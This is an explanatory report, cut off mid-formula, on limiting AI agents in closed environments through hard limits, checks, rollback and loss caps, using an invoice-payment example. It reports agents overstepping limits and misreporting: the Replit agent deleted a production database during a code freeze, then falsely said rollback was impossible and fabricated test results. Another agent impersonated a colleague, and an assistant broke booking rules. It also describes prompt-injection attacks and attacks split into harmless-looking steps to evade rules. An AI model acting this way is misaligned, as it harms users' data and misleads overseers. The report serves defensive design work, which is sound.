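# Bounded delegation to AI agents: hard limits, verification checkpoints and rollback in closed environments

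## What it means to delegate a whole task within limits

Bounded delegation means giving an AI agent, a language model that works in a loop and uses software tools, a whole task to carry out without asking anyone to approve each step. Software enforces limits on what the agent can do, the agent must pass checks, and the people responsible have prepared a way to undo its work. This arrangement belongs in closed environments, where people know the possible actions and effects in advance, can check the results, and have listed every connection to the outside. For example, a company's accounts payable agent might match 200 supplier invoices to purchase orders each night, enter them in the ledger and prepare the bank payments.

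### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. To make a ledger entry, it needs tools, such as a database query or a form for posting entries, and a harness, the ordinary software around the model that passes on its tool calls, keeps its state and applies limits and checks. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to call a tool. If it requests a call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

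In part of the invoice agent's loop, the model might request purchase order 4471, which the harness fetches. The order is for 40 chairs at €25 each, which matches the invoice, so the model requests that the harness post €1,000 to the ledger. If the next invoice has no order number, a fixed script would halt, while an agent can search by supplier and amount. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from fixed automation by this ability to revise their behaviour as observations change. The ability makes agents useful for untidy work, but it also means that nobody can list beforehand the exact steps an agent will take.

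People can control what happens between the model's request and its execution. Guo and colleagues write that "a proposal is not an executed action", because the harness validates each tool call before running or refusing it. If the prompt forbids payments above the order value, the model has an instruction that it may not follow. A harness that rejects such payments applies a hard limit, a restriction that software or credentials enforce and the agent cannot change. A hard limit covers only the calls that pass through it. For example, the Codex sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, applies to Codex's own command-line tool, and Bolin notes that tools from other providers have to enforce their own guardrails.

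### Between approving every step and approving none

A cautious company could ask a clerk to approve every tool call. Each invoice needs about five calls (read the invoice, read the order, read the delivery note, post the entry, add the payment), so a night's work comes to 1,000 approvals. At 30 seconds each, they would take more than eight hours, and using the agent would save the clerk little or no time. At the other extreme, the company could give the agent the finance department's passwords and not check the results until morning.

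People have long handled this problem by giving an employee authority up to a certain sum or over certain accounts. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) observes that institutions likewise ratify rules instead of individual actions, and uses this to define a "delegation envelope" as the set of actions that satisfy four conditions on the meaning of the request, the evidence, the procedure and the institution's own rules. The agent acts inside the envelope, must ask at its boundary, and escalates or abstains outside it.

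Software often has to infer from ordinary language whether those conditions hold, and then it has only a probability to go on. The envelope in that case contains an action *a* if

Pr(all four conditions hold for *a*) ≥ α(R(*a*)),

where R(*a*) measures how serious the action is and the threshold α never falls as R rises. A €40 stationery bill might pass at 95 per cent, and a €40,000 machine only at 99.9. An envelope of this kind is as firm as the estimate behind it, so it cannot replace a hard limit.

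People have to set the boundary before the agent starts work. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists the decisions involved: which actions are reversible, which need review before they happen, and which nobody may delegate. On who should make these decisions, it says, "The answer cannot be the agent at run time." If an agent could decide for itself whether a payment needed review, the review requirement would not effectively limit it.

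Some evidence suggests that users want something between an adviser and a fully autonomous agent. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found that people in its negotiation experiments strongly preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, although their groups gained most when a fully autonomous delegate bargained for them. The paper recommends bounded delegation to future designers as a way to close this gap between preference and benefit, but whether it would do so is still conjecture.

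### Specifying the task

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write a task specification as S = (G, I, A, B). G is the goal, a condition that the final state has to meet. I is the set of invariants, conditions that must hold wherever they apply during the work. A is the set of authorised actions and B the budget of resources. A run is then a sequence of states, actions and observations that ends in a state x_T, and it can turn out well in three ways:

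- Task completion: G is true of x_T.
- Policy-compliant completion: G is true of x_T, every action along the way belongs to A, and the invariants hold.
- Safe termination, or a safe stop: the agent leaves the task unfinished in a known, harmless state and hands it to a person, as the specification allows.

A log described by Wang and colleagues shows why completion is too coarse a measure. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run missed the goal, broke the limits (nothing in A allowed it to edit user accounts) and never came to a safe stop. Only two of its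 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and waiting longer would not have fixed either of them.

For the invoice agent, the specification could read as follows.

- **G:** each of the 200 invoices, worth €1,000 on average, ends up either in the ledger with a matching line in the payment batch, or on a list of exceptions with a reason. Only an invoice that fits no order may go on the list. Without that clause, an agent that listed all 200 would have met the goal.
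- **I:** debits equal credits; no invoice appears twice; no payment exceeds its order; every payment goes to the bank account in the supplier's file.
- **A:** read invoices, orders and delivery notes; post ledger entries; add lines to the payment batch; write to the exceptions list. Editing a supplier's file is absent, and so is releasing the batch to the bank.
- **B:** six hours, 2,000 tool calls (twice what a smooth night needs) and €250,000 in prepared payments.

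The agent succeeds when it completes the task without breaking policy. If the order database fails at 2 a.m., the agent should stop safely by finishing or removing the entry it is working on, leaving the batch unreleased and recording which invoices remain.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that permissions should name particular operations as well as tools, such as reading only certain rows of a table. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that delegate to further agents, sets ceilings on six things: the number of times authority may be passed on, cumulative damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains, and computing cost. The agent cannot negotiate these ceilings, and they can only shrink as authority passes down the chain.

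### Limits, checks and recovery

Hard limits block an action before it takes effect. A rule that checks each payment against the supplier's file will stop a transfer to an unknown account, however good the model's reasons sound. But a rule catches only the errors its author anticipated. If a supplier has two open orders for €1,000 and the agent charges the invoice to the wrong one, the rule will pass the payment because the account and the amount are both correct.

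A verification checkpoint is a point the agent cannot pass until a check of its work has succeeded. Unlike most rules, a check can deal with meaning. For example, it can compare the delivery note with the ledger entry and find that the chairs were recorded as printer paper. But it cannot repair the error, and in Wang and colleagues' comparison of controls, tests and model judges detect errors without restoring anything.

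Recovery deals with mistakes that got past the limits and the first checks. It can take the form of rollback, which returns to a saved state and discards everything since, or compensation, a new action, such as a refund, that offsets an effect nobody can erase. Recovery depends on somebody noticing the mistake, and restoring one part of a system may leave changes elsewhere in place. In the chat case, restoring the agent's memory would have left the account under its new name.

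Having one of these protections does not guarantee the others. An agent may have permission to take an action that nobody can reverse. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) starts from this problem in its work on agent tools. Where staging is possible, it eases the problem. The harness holds an action's effect in a queue or a private copy, and the effect commits, meaning it becomes permanent or visible to others, only after the check is over. Deleting a staged mistake is far easier than undoing a committed one.

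The word "checkpoint" is used in two senses. In *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), it means a pause in which an agent asks a person for approval. In the older usage of *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981), a program "checkpoints" its state by copying it to a backup, and many agent products use the word this way. A vendor that promises "a checkpoint every 20 invoices" could therefore mean that something examines the work every 20 invoices, or that software saves a copy and nobody looks at it. Here, a verification checkpoint is always a check, and a saved state is a restore point.

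### What can be undone

Engineers of databases and fault-tolerant systems worked out most of these ideas between 1975 and 1987. Brian Randell's recovery blocks (1975), which Wang and colleagues cite among the older techniques, save a program's state, test the result of a step and, if the test fails, restore the state and try another version. Gray, at Tandem Computers, described the transaction, a group of actions that either all take effect or have no effect. He took the idea from contract law, which is also the source for *Overlaying Governance* (2026) when it treats delegation as a conditional transfer of duties. Once a transaction commits, only a further, compensating transaction can alter its effects. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) extended the scheme to long jobs by dividing each into a sequence of smaller transactions. The database system guarantees that either all of them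 finish or compensating transactions amend the part already done. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies this to agents, whose work commits only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves its invariants. The scheme fits agents imperfectly because a model composes a repeated request afresh, while conventional software can repeat it word for word. Wang and colleagues warn that the receiving system may then fail to recognise the repeat as a duplicate.

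This history gives us three classes of effect. Some effects can be rolled back. If an agent creates a file, for example, deleting it restores the previous state. Others can only be compensated for. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a booked ticket, which the traveller can cancel for a fee. The rest are irreversible, such as deleting data that had no backup or, in an example Gray gave in an interview with the magazine Dr. Dobb's, drilling a hole in a piece of metal.

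Rollback is the most demanding of these claims. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for it: a full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever undoes the change must be able to restore that state alone, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A deleted public post fails the third requirement because its readers may remember it.

Payments are harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. Gray's example of compensation is a person who received too little and then gets the difference, whereas Zhai and colleagues class a settled payment as irreversible. The direction of the error explains much of the disagreement. A company can correct an underpayment by itself, but to correct an overpayment it needs the supplier to return the money, which a fraudster won't do. Waghmare and Sufi have a separate class, "hard to recover", for effects whose repair depends on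 a human or an outside process. It is safer to treat these effects as irreversible when an agent works alone at night.

Classification takes judgement even with good definitions. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 agent tools. Of these, 203 have a draft label other than "no effect", including 115 labelled "irreversible". When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of 148 ratings matched the registry and 67 were more severe. Some of the differences depended on whether an outsider might have observed the change and on who would carry out the recovery. Sufi was the only reviewer and a co-author, so the figures are weak evidence of the true error rate. They still suggest that a company should classify each tool according to how it runs in its own systems, rather than rely on a label attached to the tool's name.

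For the invoice agent, we assume that ledger entries stay provisional until the books close at 8 a.m. and that the bank receives nothing until the company releases the batch.

| Tool | What it changes | If the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, orders and delivery notes | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Post a ledger entry | The night's provisional entries | Rollback until 8 a.m.; after that, a correcting entry (compensation) |
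| Add a line to the payment batch | A queue inside the company | Rollback until release; once the bank has paid, treat as irreversible |
| Write to the exceptions list | A list for the finance staff | Rollback until someone acts on it |

The correcting entry follows a rule that Gray traces back to clay tablets: accountants never alter the books but add an entry that makes up for the error. Most of the danger lies in the payment batch. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which grades twelve classes of action by reversibility and consequence, classes drafts for a person as fully reversible and payment execution as irreversible. The invoice agent only drafts. Its mistakes become irreversible when the bank executes the batch, so the hours between the batch's completion and its release are the last in which an error can be caught with almost no loss.

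## Deciding whether a task is safe to hand over

The company chose not to let the invoice agent release payments. It has to make such choices before it sets any limits or checks, and sometimes it should not hand over any of the task. It can decide most cases by answering five questions.

1. Can the company list every action the agent could take? If not, it cannot write limits that cover them all, and the task is not ready.
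2. Can someone check the result without trusting the agent? If not, nobody will know whether the task succeeded, and again it is not ready.
3. Can the company stage each effect, roll it back or compensate for it? A person should keep any action for which the answer is no.
4. Will the agent read material that outsiders can write? If so, the company should assume that somebody will try to mislead it.
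5. Can the company afford the worst loss? If not, it has to lower the caps or keep the task.

We can list the invoice agent's possible actions without predicting their order, because it has only a handful of tools and everyone can see what each one changes. This is much harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen and browser. Singapore's infocommunications and media regulator, IMDA, points out in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that such an agent can do anything a person could do at the same machine.

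*Intelligent AI Delegation* contrasts formal proofs, which a program can verify, with open-ended research, which needs either a trusted delegate or expensive human oversight. The invoice task is closer to the proofs, because a program can recompute each total from the order and the delivery note. The program has to fetch both documents from the original systems, since a check against the agent's summary of them would show only whether the agent's own outputs are consistent.

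Outsiders write supplier invoices, so the invoice agent is exposed to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. An invoice might say, "Our bank details have changed; use the account below." The rule that every payment goes to the account in the supplier's file would stop that attempt. To find other attempts that could get past this rule, IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping every route untrusted data can take through the system.

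Some parts of a job can be safe to hand over when others are not. Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, scored each type of internal IT ticket on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 per cent of tickets without an engineer, subject to biweekly audits. For another 30 per cent, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

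The case study reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rate, so it is better evidence of how to sort tasks than of whether Dayos sorted them correctly. Dayos puts password resets and access requests in its "fully reversible" tier, which looks doubtful, because an engineer can reset a password again but cannot take back whatever an intruder copied in the meantime.

### When the task itself is unclear

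These questions assume that the company knows what a correct result would be. *Toward a Science of Intent*, from April 2026, covers cases in which the company does not know or has not told the agent. The paper distinguishes a closed-world solver from an open-world agent. The solver works on a problem that comes with a checker, such as chess, where the rules define legal moves and winning. The agent has to help establish what counts as a valid action before it acts. "Closed" has a narrower meaning here than in "closed environment", since a task can have a perfect checker and still run on a machine with an unlisted internet connection.

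The paper represents what remains unsettled as a closure-gap vector with four components,

C = (C_sem, C_evid, C_proc, C_inst),

where each component is C_i = 1 − Pr(dimension *i* is specified well enough, given the instructions and the history so far). A component of 0 means that this side of the task is settled, and a component near 1 means that it is wide open. The largest gap determines what the agent should do next.

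| Gap | Question | Example from the invoice task | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | What does the request mean? | Does a half-delivered order count as a match? | Ask |
| Evidentiary | On what grounds may the agent act? | Is this the current price list? | Fetch the current source and reject the old one |
| Procedural | By what method? | Which tool records a credit note, and what reverses it? | Use the approved tool and define the rollback |
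| Institutional | On whose authority? | Who may approve an invoice that fits no order? | Escalate or abstain |

If the vector for one invoice were (0.3, 0.02, 0.01, 0), the agent should ask about partial deliveries, because hours of further searching would not reduce the 0.3. Nobody can measure these numbers directly in a running system, so for now the vector is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement. The paper calls the underlying indicator idealised and offers proxies, such as how often the agent asks for clarification or is refused a permission, but warns that the proxies are not the gaps themselves.

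It helps to separate two failures that look alike from outside. Suppose the agent searches only by the supplier's name and reports that an invoice has no order. The task was clear, but the agent did too little work, which the paper calls undersearch. Now suppose the agent finds the order and correctly calculates the total, but from a price list that the company withdrew last month. The paper calls this misclosure. The result would pass a plausible test of competence, but nobody should approve it, because one of the four conditions was missing, wrong or broken. More computing time is a sensible remedy for undersearch, but it is unlikely to cure misclosure, since nobody has told the agent that withdrawn price lists are inadmissible. The opposite error is overclosure, in which the agent's limits are narrower than policy requires and it interrupts somebody over a trivial entry that it could have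 deleted.

Once people have settled the four conditions, they can authorise a range of actions in advance. This range is the delegation envelope described earlier. The paper's worked example is an agent that rebooks business travel. The agent may hold a new fare if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the price rises by no more than 200. It may not buy the ticket, and it refers international trips to a person.

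A list of permitted actions doesn't fully define the envelope, because actions that are harmless individually can be unacceptable together. A company may let an employee draft payments and approve payments, but not both in the same workflow. Under the paper's rule, a sequence of actions is therefore allowed only if every action lies inside the envelope and the whole sequence meets a further condition, G, which covers things like ordering, separation of duties and cumulative risk. For the invoice agent, G would have to rule out splitting a €20,000 invoice into four payments of €5,000. The paper also proposes measuring whether an envelope is stable by rewording the instructions and comparing which actions fall inside it before and after. A company can't rely on an envelope if paraphrasing the instructions is enough to let a payment through.

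None of this has experimental support yet. *Toward a Science of Intent* predicts that closing the largest gap will work better than extra search when gaps are large, and worse when they are small. It proposes a benchmark that would alter one condition at a time, for instance by making a source out of date, but reports no results. Its two authors, Maximiliano Armesto and Christophe Kolb, are executives at Taller Technologies, whose products the paper uses as examples.

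### Working out the worst loss

Suppose the company now lets the invoice agent release payments itself, at up to 40 an hour and €5,000 each, and that it takes 30 minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent. Twenty payments can go out in that time, so as much as €100,000 can leave. In general,

worst loss = min(r × m × t, C),

where r is the maximum rate of actions, m the largest loss per action, t the time needed to detect a fault and stop it, and C any cap on the total.

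| Arrangement | Most that can leave before anyone intervenes |
|---|---|
| Fault stopped after 30 minutes, no total cap | €100,000 |
| Fault stopped after five hours, no total cap | €1,000,000 |
| Nightly cap of €50,000 | €50,000 |
| All payments held until a morning check | Nothing |

The nightly cap halves the first figure, but the 200 invoices total about €200,000, so on an ordinary night the agent would hit the cap with roughly three-quarters of the money still to pay. Holding the payments until the morning check avoids this and delays them by only a few hours. However, if a bad batch passes that check, up to €250,000 can be paid out, which is the task specification's budget for prepared payments.

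The bound is reliable only if its inputs are. The harness has to enforce the limit of forty payments an hour, because an agent that normally works at that pace may work much faster when something goes wrong. Detection time is the least reliable input, since it is a guess about how quickly people and alarms will catch a problem. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because every action runs under a trusted identity.

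In such a case, t could be weeks. A nightly cap would still hold, but it resets every evening, so ten nights at €50,000 add up to €500,000. The company needs a second cap covering the longest period a fault could plausibly stay hidden. If it runs several agents, it also has to add their caps together.

The formula works when harm accumulates action by action, as it does with payments. It doesn't work for data leaks, because a single query could copy the bank details of every supplier, leaving no sensible figure to enter for m. Stopping the agent does not stop the damage either, because whoever holds the copy can go on using it. For such tasks, the company has to limit what the agent can read and where it can send anything. Errors that spread through other systems cause a similar problem, because one small action can have a costly result elsewhere. In IMDA's example, an invented stock figure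 leads later steps in a supply chain to order far too much or too little.

### What official guidance recommends

The Australian document is joint guidance by six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), published in May 2026. On where to start, it says organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They should begin with clearly defined tasks, widen the agent's access in stages as evaluations support it, and withdraw autonomy after failures. They should also classify the agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

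On a literal reading, the invoice agent fails this test because it handles bank details and prepares payments. The company could start with a smaller version, in which the agent matches invoices to orders and names the supplier. Ordinary software would then look up the account number, so the model never sees it. Someone in finance would still release the batch of payments.

In August 2026 an AI assistant in Australia changed a gym-booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and could not reverse the change. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by extending its advice to individuals, telling them to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Later that month the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice that organisations should first assess how much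 autonomy a system needs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

Users do not seem to limit AI assistants to low-risk work. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) used a language model to rate the stakes of 250,000 conversations with AI assistants and found that people bring them substantial, consequential tasks. But when an assistant only gives advice, the user still has to act on it, so the finding may not apply to agents that act themselves.

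### Whether ordinary automation would do better

If a company can list every action, check every result and undo every effect, it may be able to write a conventional program for the task instead of using an agent. The Five Eyes agencies partly concede this when they ask organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. IMDA also says that fixed workflows may serve some uses better.

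An experiment from November 2026 supports the objection. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared a conventional script with an agent at fetching breast-imaging reports for 69 patients from a laboratory's web portal, and repeated the test a week later. The script was correct on 98.90 per cent of the exams and the agent on 96.49 per cent. The script took 16 seconds per patient and the agent took 207, and each report cost about a sixth as much with the script as with the agent.

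The script and the agent also made different kinds of errors. The script's five wrong downloads came from a bug in how it selected part of the page. The researchers found the bug in the logs and fixed it, and a company would need to make that kind of repair only once. The agent, however, missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, and the researchers could not say why.

The result is limited because the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small model well behind current ones. The portal's layout also never changed, so Schulz and colleagues could not test adaptability, the supposed reason to use an agent. Better models should narrow the accuracy gap, but they seem less likely to beat a script on cost when every page looks the same.

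The best argument for using an agent when the list of actions is short is that the steps can still vary. For example, suppliers bill two deliveries together or misspell their own names, and a program that anticipated every variation would be long and fragile. *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* (2026) notes that agents can attempt work that rule-based automation could not, with varying success.

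Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, turn this decision into a test that a team completes before choosing an agent. A suitable task meets most of six criteria: the steps cannot be fixed in advance, the material is unstructured, the work spans several systems, progress can be evaluated, the team can contain the risk, and the agent should beat the simpler alternative by a margin stated beforehand. Some findings rule out an agent whatever else is true, such as finding that a fixed workflow already performs adequately.

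In one of Arora and colleagues' examples, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges passes the test on condition that it cuts delays and medication errors by at least 20 per cent over 90 patient episodes. In another, a code-review agent fails four of the test's six parts, and a single prompted model is used instead. Arora and colleagues developed the test with two experienced practitioners and have not yet validated it on real systems, but requiring a set margin of improvement is still worthwhile. The invoice company might require the agent to clear half of the invoices that a script rejects over 60 nights, with no more errors than its clerks make.

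A model can also write the conventional program. In *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation*, Wrenn and Raykov (2026) at IBM asked six models to write automation workflows for 29 IT tasks, across 2,784 runs. The best model produced a structurally valid workflow in 97.8 per cent of its runs. A structurally valid workflow may still not do what the user meant, so somebody has to test it. For a stable task, though, the company could test it once rather than every night.

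For the invoices, combining a script with the agent is probably best. If 170 of the 200 match an order exactly, the script can process those and leave 30 to the agent. Even if the agent could release payments of up to €5,000 each, it could lose at most €150,000 in a night, compared with €1 million if it handled all 200. The drawback is that the agent then gets every odd invoice, and a fraudulent invoice is more likely to be among those 30 than among the 170.

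## Setting limits that the agent cannot change

Because the agent gets all the odd invoices, its limits have to hold even when the text of an invoice misleads the model. An instruction in the prompt cannot guarantee that. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often models break such instructions on a benchmark where an agent serves airline customers under a written policy. The agent ran on Gemma 4 26B, a model small enough for a company's own servers, and had the policy in its prompt. Of its calls that changed a record, 66.3 per cent broke the policy (36.8 per cent on a looser reading of one clause). With fixed rules between the model and its tools, the figure fell to 2.6 per cent. The best current models probably follow instructions more reliably, but a company can't know in advance when they will fail to.

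### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with the AI agent on Replit, a platform for writing and hosting software. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. It still deleted the production database, which held live records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

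Fortune reported that the agent, when questioned, admitted to running unauthorised commands and to "panicking" when its queries returned no results. The model generated this explanation after the event, so it is poor evidence of the cause. The deletion was possible because the application's test and live versions shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised, and the agent could run destructive commands on it. According to SaaStr, Replit's architecture had no way to enforce a freeze, so the freeze was only an instruction to the agent.

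The agent then told Lemkin that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that reversed database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which may be enough to explain the false statement. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page, which dates the incident to 18 July, also lists fabricated test results and says that the claim about rollback delayed recovery. People who rely on an agent should therefore learn in advance, from a source other than the agent, how to reverse its changes.

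Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin kept using Replit after what he called "mega improvements". According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now change the development database but can read production data only through a read-only copy. Some shared databases from the older system remained until Replit shut them down on 8 June 2026.

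The agent can still affect live data in one way. When the user publishes a new version, Replit applies any changes the agent has made to the development database's structure to the production database too, and removing a column there can delete live data. Replit flags such changes and waits for the user's approval, so protection here depends on a person reading the warning.

Replit's *Data recovery* says that users can return a production database to any moment in the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan. But they have to restore the application's code separately, and someone who restores only one may end up with code that doesn't match the database.

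### What the agent can log in to

Replit's main fix was to change the agent's credentials, which are the first layer to set. The system that holds the data enforces a credential's limits, so they still apply if the harness has a bug. The invoice agent, for instance, should have no login for the bank.

These limits add administrative work because somebody has to create a separate account for each agent and revise it whenever the job changes. People also have to do whatever the agent no longer can. In *Go back to unified Database*, the Replit user ericgurr asked how to return to a shared database because the agent could correct errors only in the development copy.

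A credential that is too narrow will give the agent permission errors on the first night, but one that is too wide causes no errors, so somebody has to check for it. Replit suggests comparing the addresses of the two databases, since matching addresses may mean that they are still the same database. In a later case, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that an outage at Amazon Web Services followed changes that engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make. Amazon blamed "user error", but regardless of who was at fault, the agent had enough access to change a live service.

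### Allowed tools and arguments

Credentials are too coarse to separate a correct payment from a wrong one made through the same account. For that, the harness has to inspect each call. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system that does this with rules about tools and their arguments. Two rules for the invoice agent, in Progent's notation, could be:

```
forbid add_payment_line
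  when { not (account in SUPPLIER_ACCOUNTS) },
  fallback "Use the account in the supplier's file."

allow add_payment_line
  when { amount <= 5000 }
```

Progent tests the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. If an invoice with "new bank details" leads the model to request €1,000 for an unknown account, the "forbid" rule matches and the model gets the message instead of a payment line. A request for €1,000 to a listed account passes. A request for €9,000 matches no rule, so Progent blocks it. It also blocks calls to any tool that the rules don't mention. A rule can also end the run or ask the user instead of returning a message.

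The example has a weakness. Progent's conditions compare arguments with fixed values, so the first rule would let the agent pay the chair supplier's invoice to the printer supplier, whose account is also on the list. AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a month earlier, lets the rule call a piece of ordinary code:

```
rule @pay_the_right_supplier
trigger add_payment_line
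check !account_matches_invoice_supplier
enforce stop
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule. The check is a function that a programmer writes. Here it looks up the supplier's file, and the exclamation mark means "not". If the account does not match, AgentSpec ends the run. A rule can instead ask the user, take a prepared action or have the model reconsider. AgentSpec allows any action that no rule catches, so if someone forgets a rule, the action goes unchecked, whereas Progent would refuse it.

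Wang, Poskitt and Sun report that their rules stopped more than 90 per cent of unsafe code executions. In simulated household tasks, the rules prevented every hazardous action in ten categories, but the agent completed 54.3 per cent of safe tasks, down from 58.6 per cent without the rules.

Shi and colleagues tested a more ambitious use of Progent, in which a model writes the policy from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Before a revised policy P′ takes effect, a solver, a program that settles logical questions by exact methods, checks whether

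A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Progent applies a policy revision without approval if it only removes permissions. Somebody has to approve any other revision, which was necessary for 6 per cent of revisions. Text hidden in an email may lead the model to propose a wider policy, but cannot put that policy into effect. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, even with the system set to approve every expansion automatically. On a second benchmark, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent.

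Yu and colleagues later tested Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with Gemma 4 26B as both the agent and the policy writer. Attack success fell from 46.5 to 5.6 per cent, but the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it also fell, from 79.2 to 62.5 per cent. Twelve of the sixteen attacks that still succeeded occurred on two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill. The user had not named the recipient's account, so a policy written from the request could not rule out the attacker's account.

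This is close to the invoice agent's situation, and it suggests the company should take the permitted accounts from its own records instead of having a model infer them. *Bounded Agents* reports an outside comparison in which no attack succeeded against Progent with hand-written policies. Yu and colleagues' own system also stopped every attack on the banking tasks, but it refused one of the legitimate bills because the account number appeared only in the bill.

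These rules need continual maintenance. *AIR* (2026), a study of rules for responding to agent incidents, needed 20 to 25 rules for each of three kinds of agent and found that a new type of risk usually required a new rule. Rules also depend on tool names. When *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) applied AgentSpec rules written for one set of tools to another set, the rules caught almost nothing, because a rule about sending a channel message does not cover sending an email.

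Overly strict rules are easier to notice than loose ones. In *AgentLTL* (2026), blocking calls with a warning added about six tool calls per run for one model and about ten for another, so a sudden rise in calls can indicate that a rule is too strict. Yu and colleagues describe a rule that required authentication before any action and so blocked the authentication tools themselves. They recommend testing new rules against records of successful runs before using them. In one case, this exposed a rule that would have refused 95.9 per cent of the calls it governed.

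### Isolation, caps and stopping

Rules on tool calls cannot check what a program does once the agent runs it. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that called a script named "secure_archive.py". The script made an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file without the integrity check that the policy required. Only the call to the script was visible to the monitor. File and network isolation restricts the script as well as the agent, because the operating system enforces it. Isolation would have kept the script away from files outside its folder, but not from the file it was meant to archive.

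The invoice agent does not need to run scripts, so the company can leave that tool out. The company can also permit connections only to the systems the job uses. The list of permitted addresses has to be maintained because software updates can change which ones a program needs. If the list leaves out a required address, connections fail, and the agent may report a delivery note as missing when it could not reach the server. Unneeded addresses on the list go unnoticed until somebody deliberately tries one that should be blocked.

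Caps limit the damage from actions that pass every other rule. Li and colleagues found a set of agent instructions from NVIDIA that lacked a retry limit, so the agent kept resubmitting computing jobs after failures. NVIDIA acknowledged that this could cost real money. The harness should subtract each payment from the cap before it runs the call. If it subtracts afterwards, two simultaneous payments can both pass when there is room for only one. The company will notice a cap that is too low because invoices are left over on busy nights. A cap that is too high never takes effect, so the company should record how close each night's payments come to it and adjust it as the volume of invoices changes.

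The last layer determines what happens when the agent cannot continue. When Progent refuses a call, by default it instructs the model to try other tools or arguments and finish the task. That is reasonable after a mistyped date, but after a refused payment it encourages the model to look for a way around the rule. A few refusals of that kind should end the run. *Bounded Agents* also refuses any action if the log is unreachable, because nobody could later reconstruct what the agent did. Each stop leaves work for a person, and somebody has to rehearse stopping the agent at awkward moments. The stop procedure is faulty if there are half-finished entries in the morning, and the stop conditions are too sensitive if trivial errors frequently end the run.

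### Harmful sequences of permitted calls

Suppose a supplier sends two invoices of €1,000 with different numbers for order 4471, which is worth €1,000. Each payment satisfies a rule that no payment may exceed the value of its order, so the company will pay €2,000. To catch this, the harness has to record what it has already allowed against the order.

Attackers can exploit the same gap. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* reports that AgentSpec never fired on attacks split into harmless-looking steps, and that 80 to 100 per cent of those attacks succeeded.

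Rules about the history of a run can help, but only if the log contains what they need. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one type of risky action. The rule for destructive actions is

□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a)),

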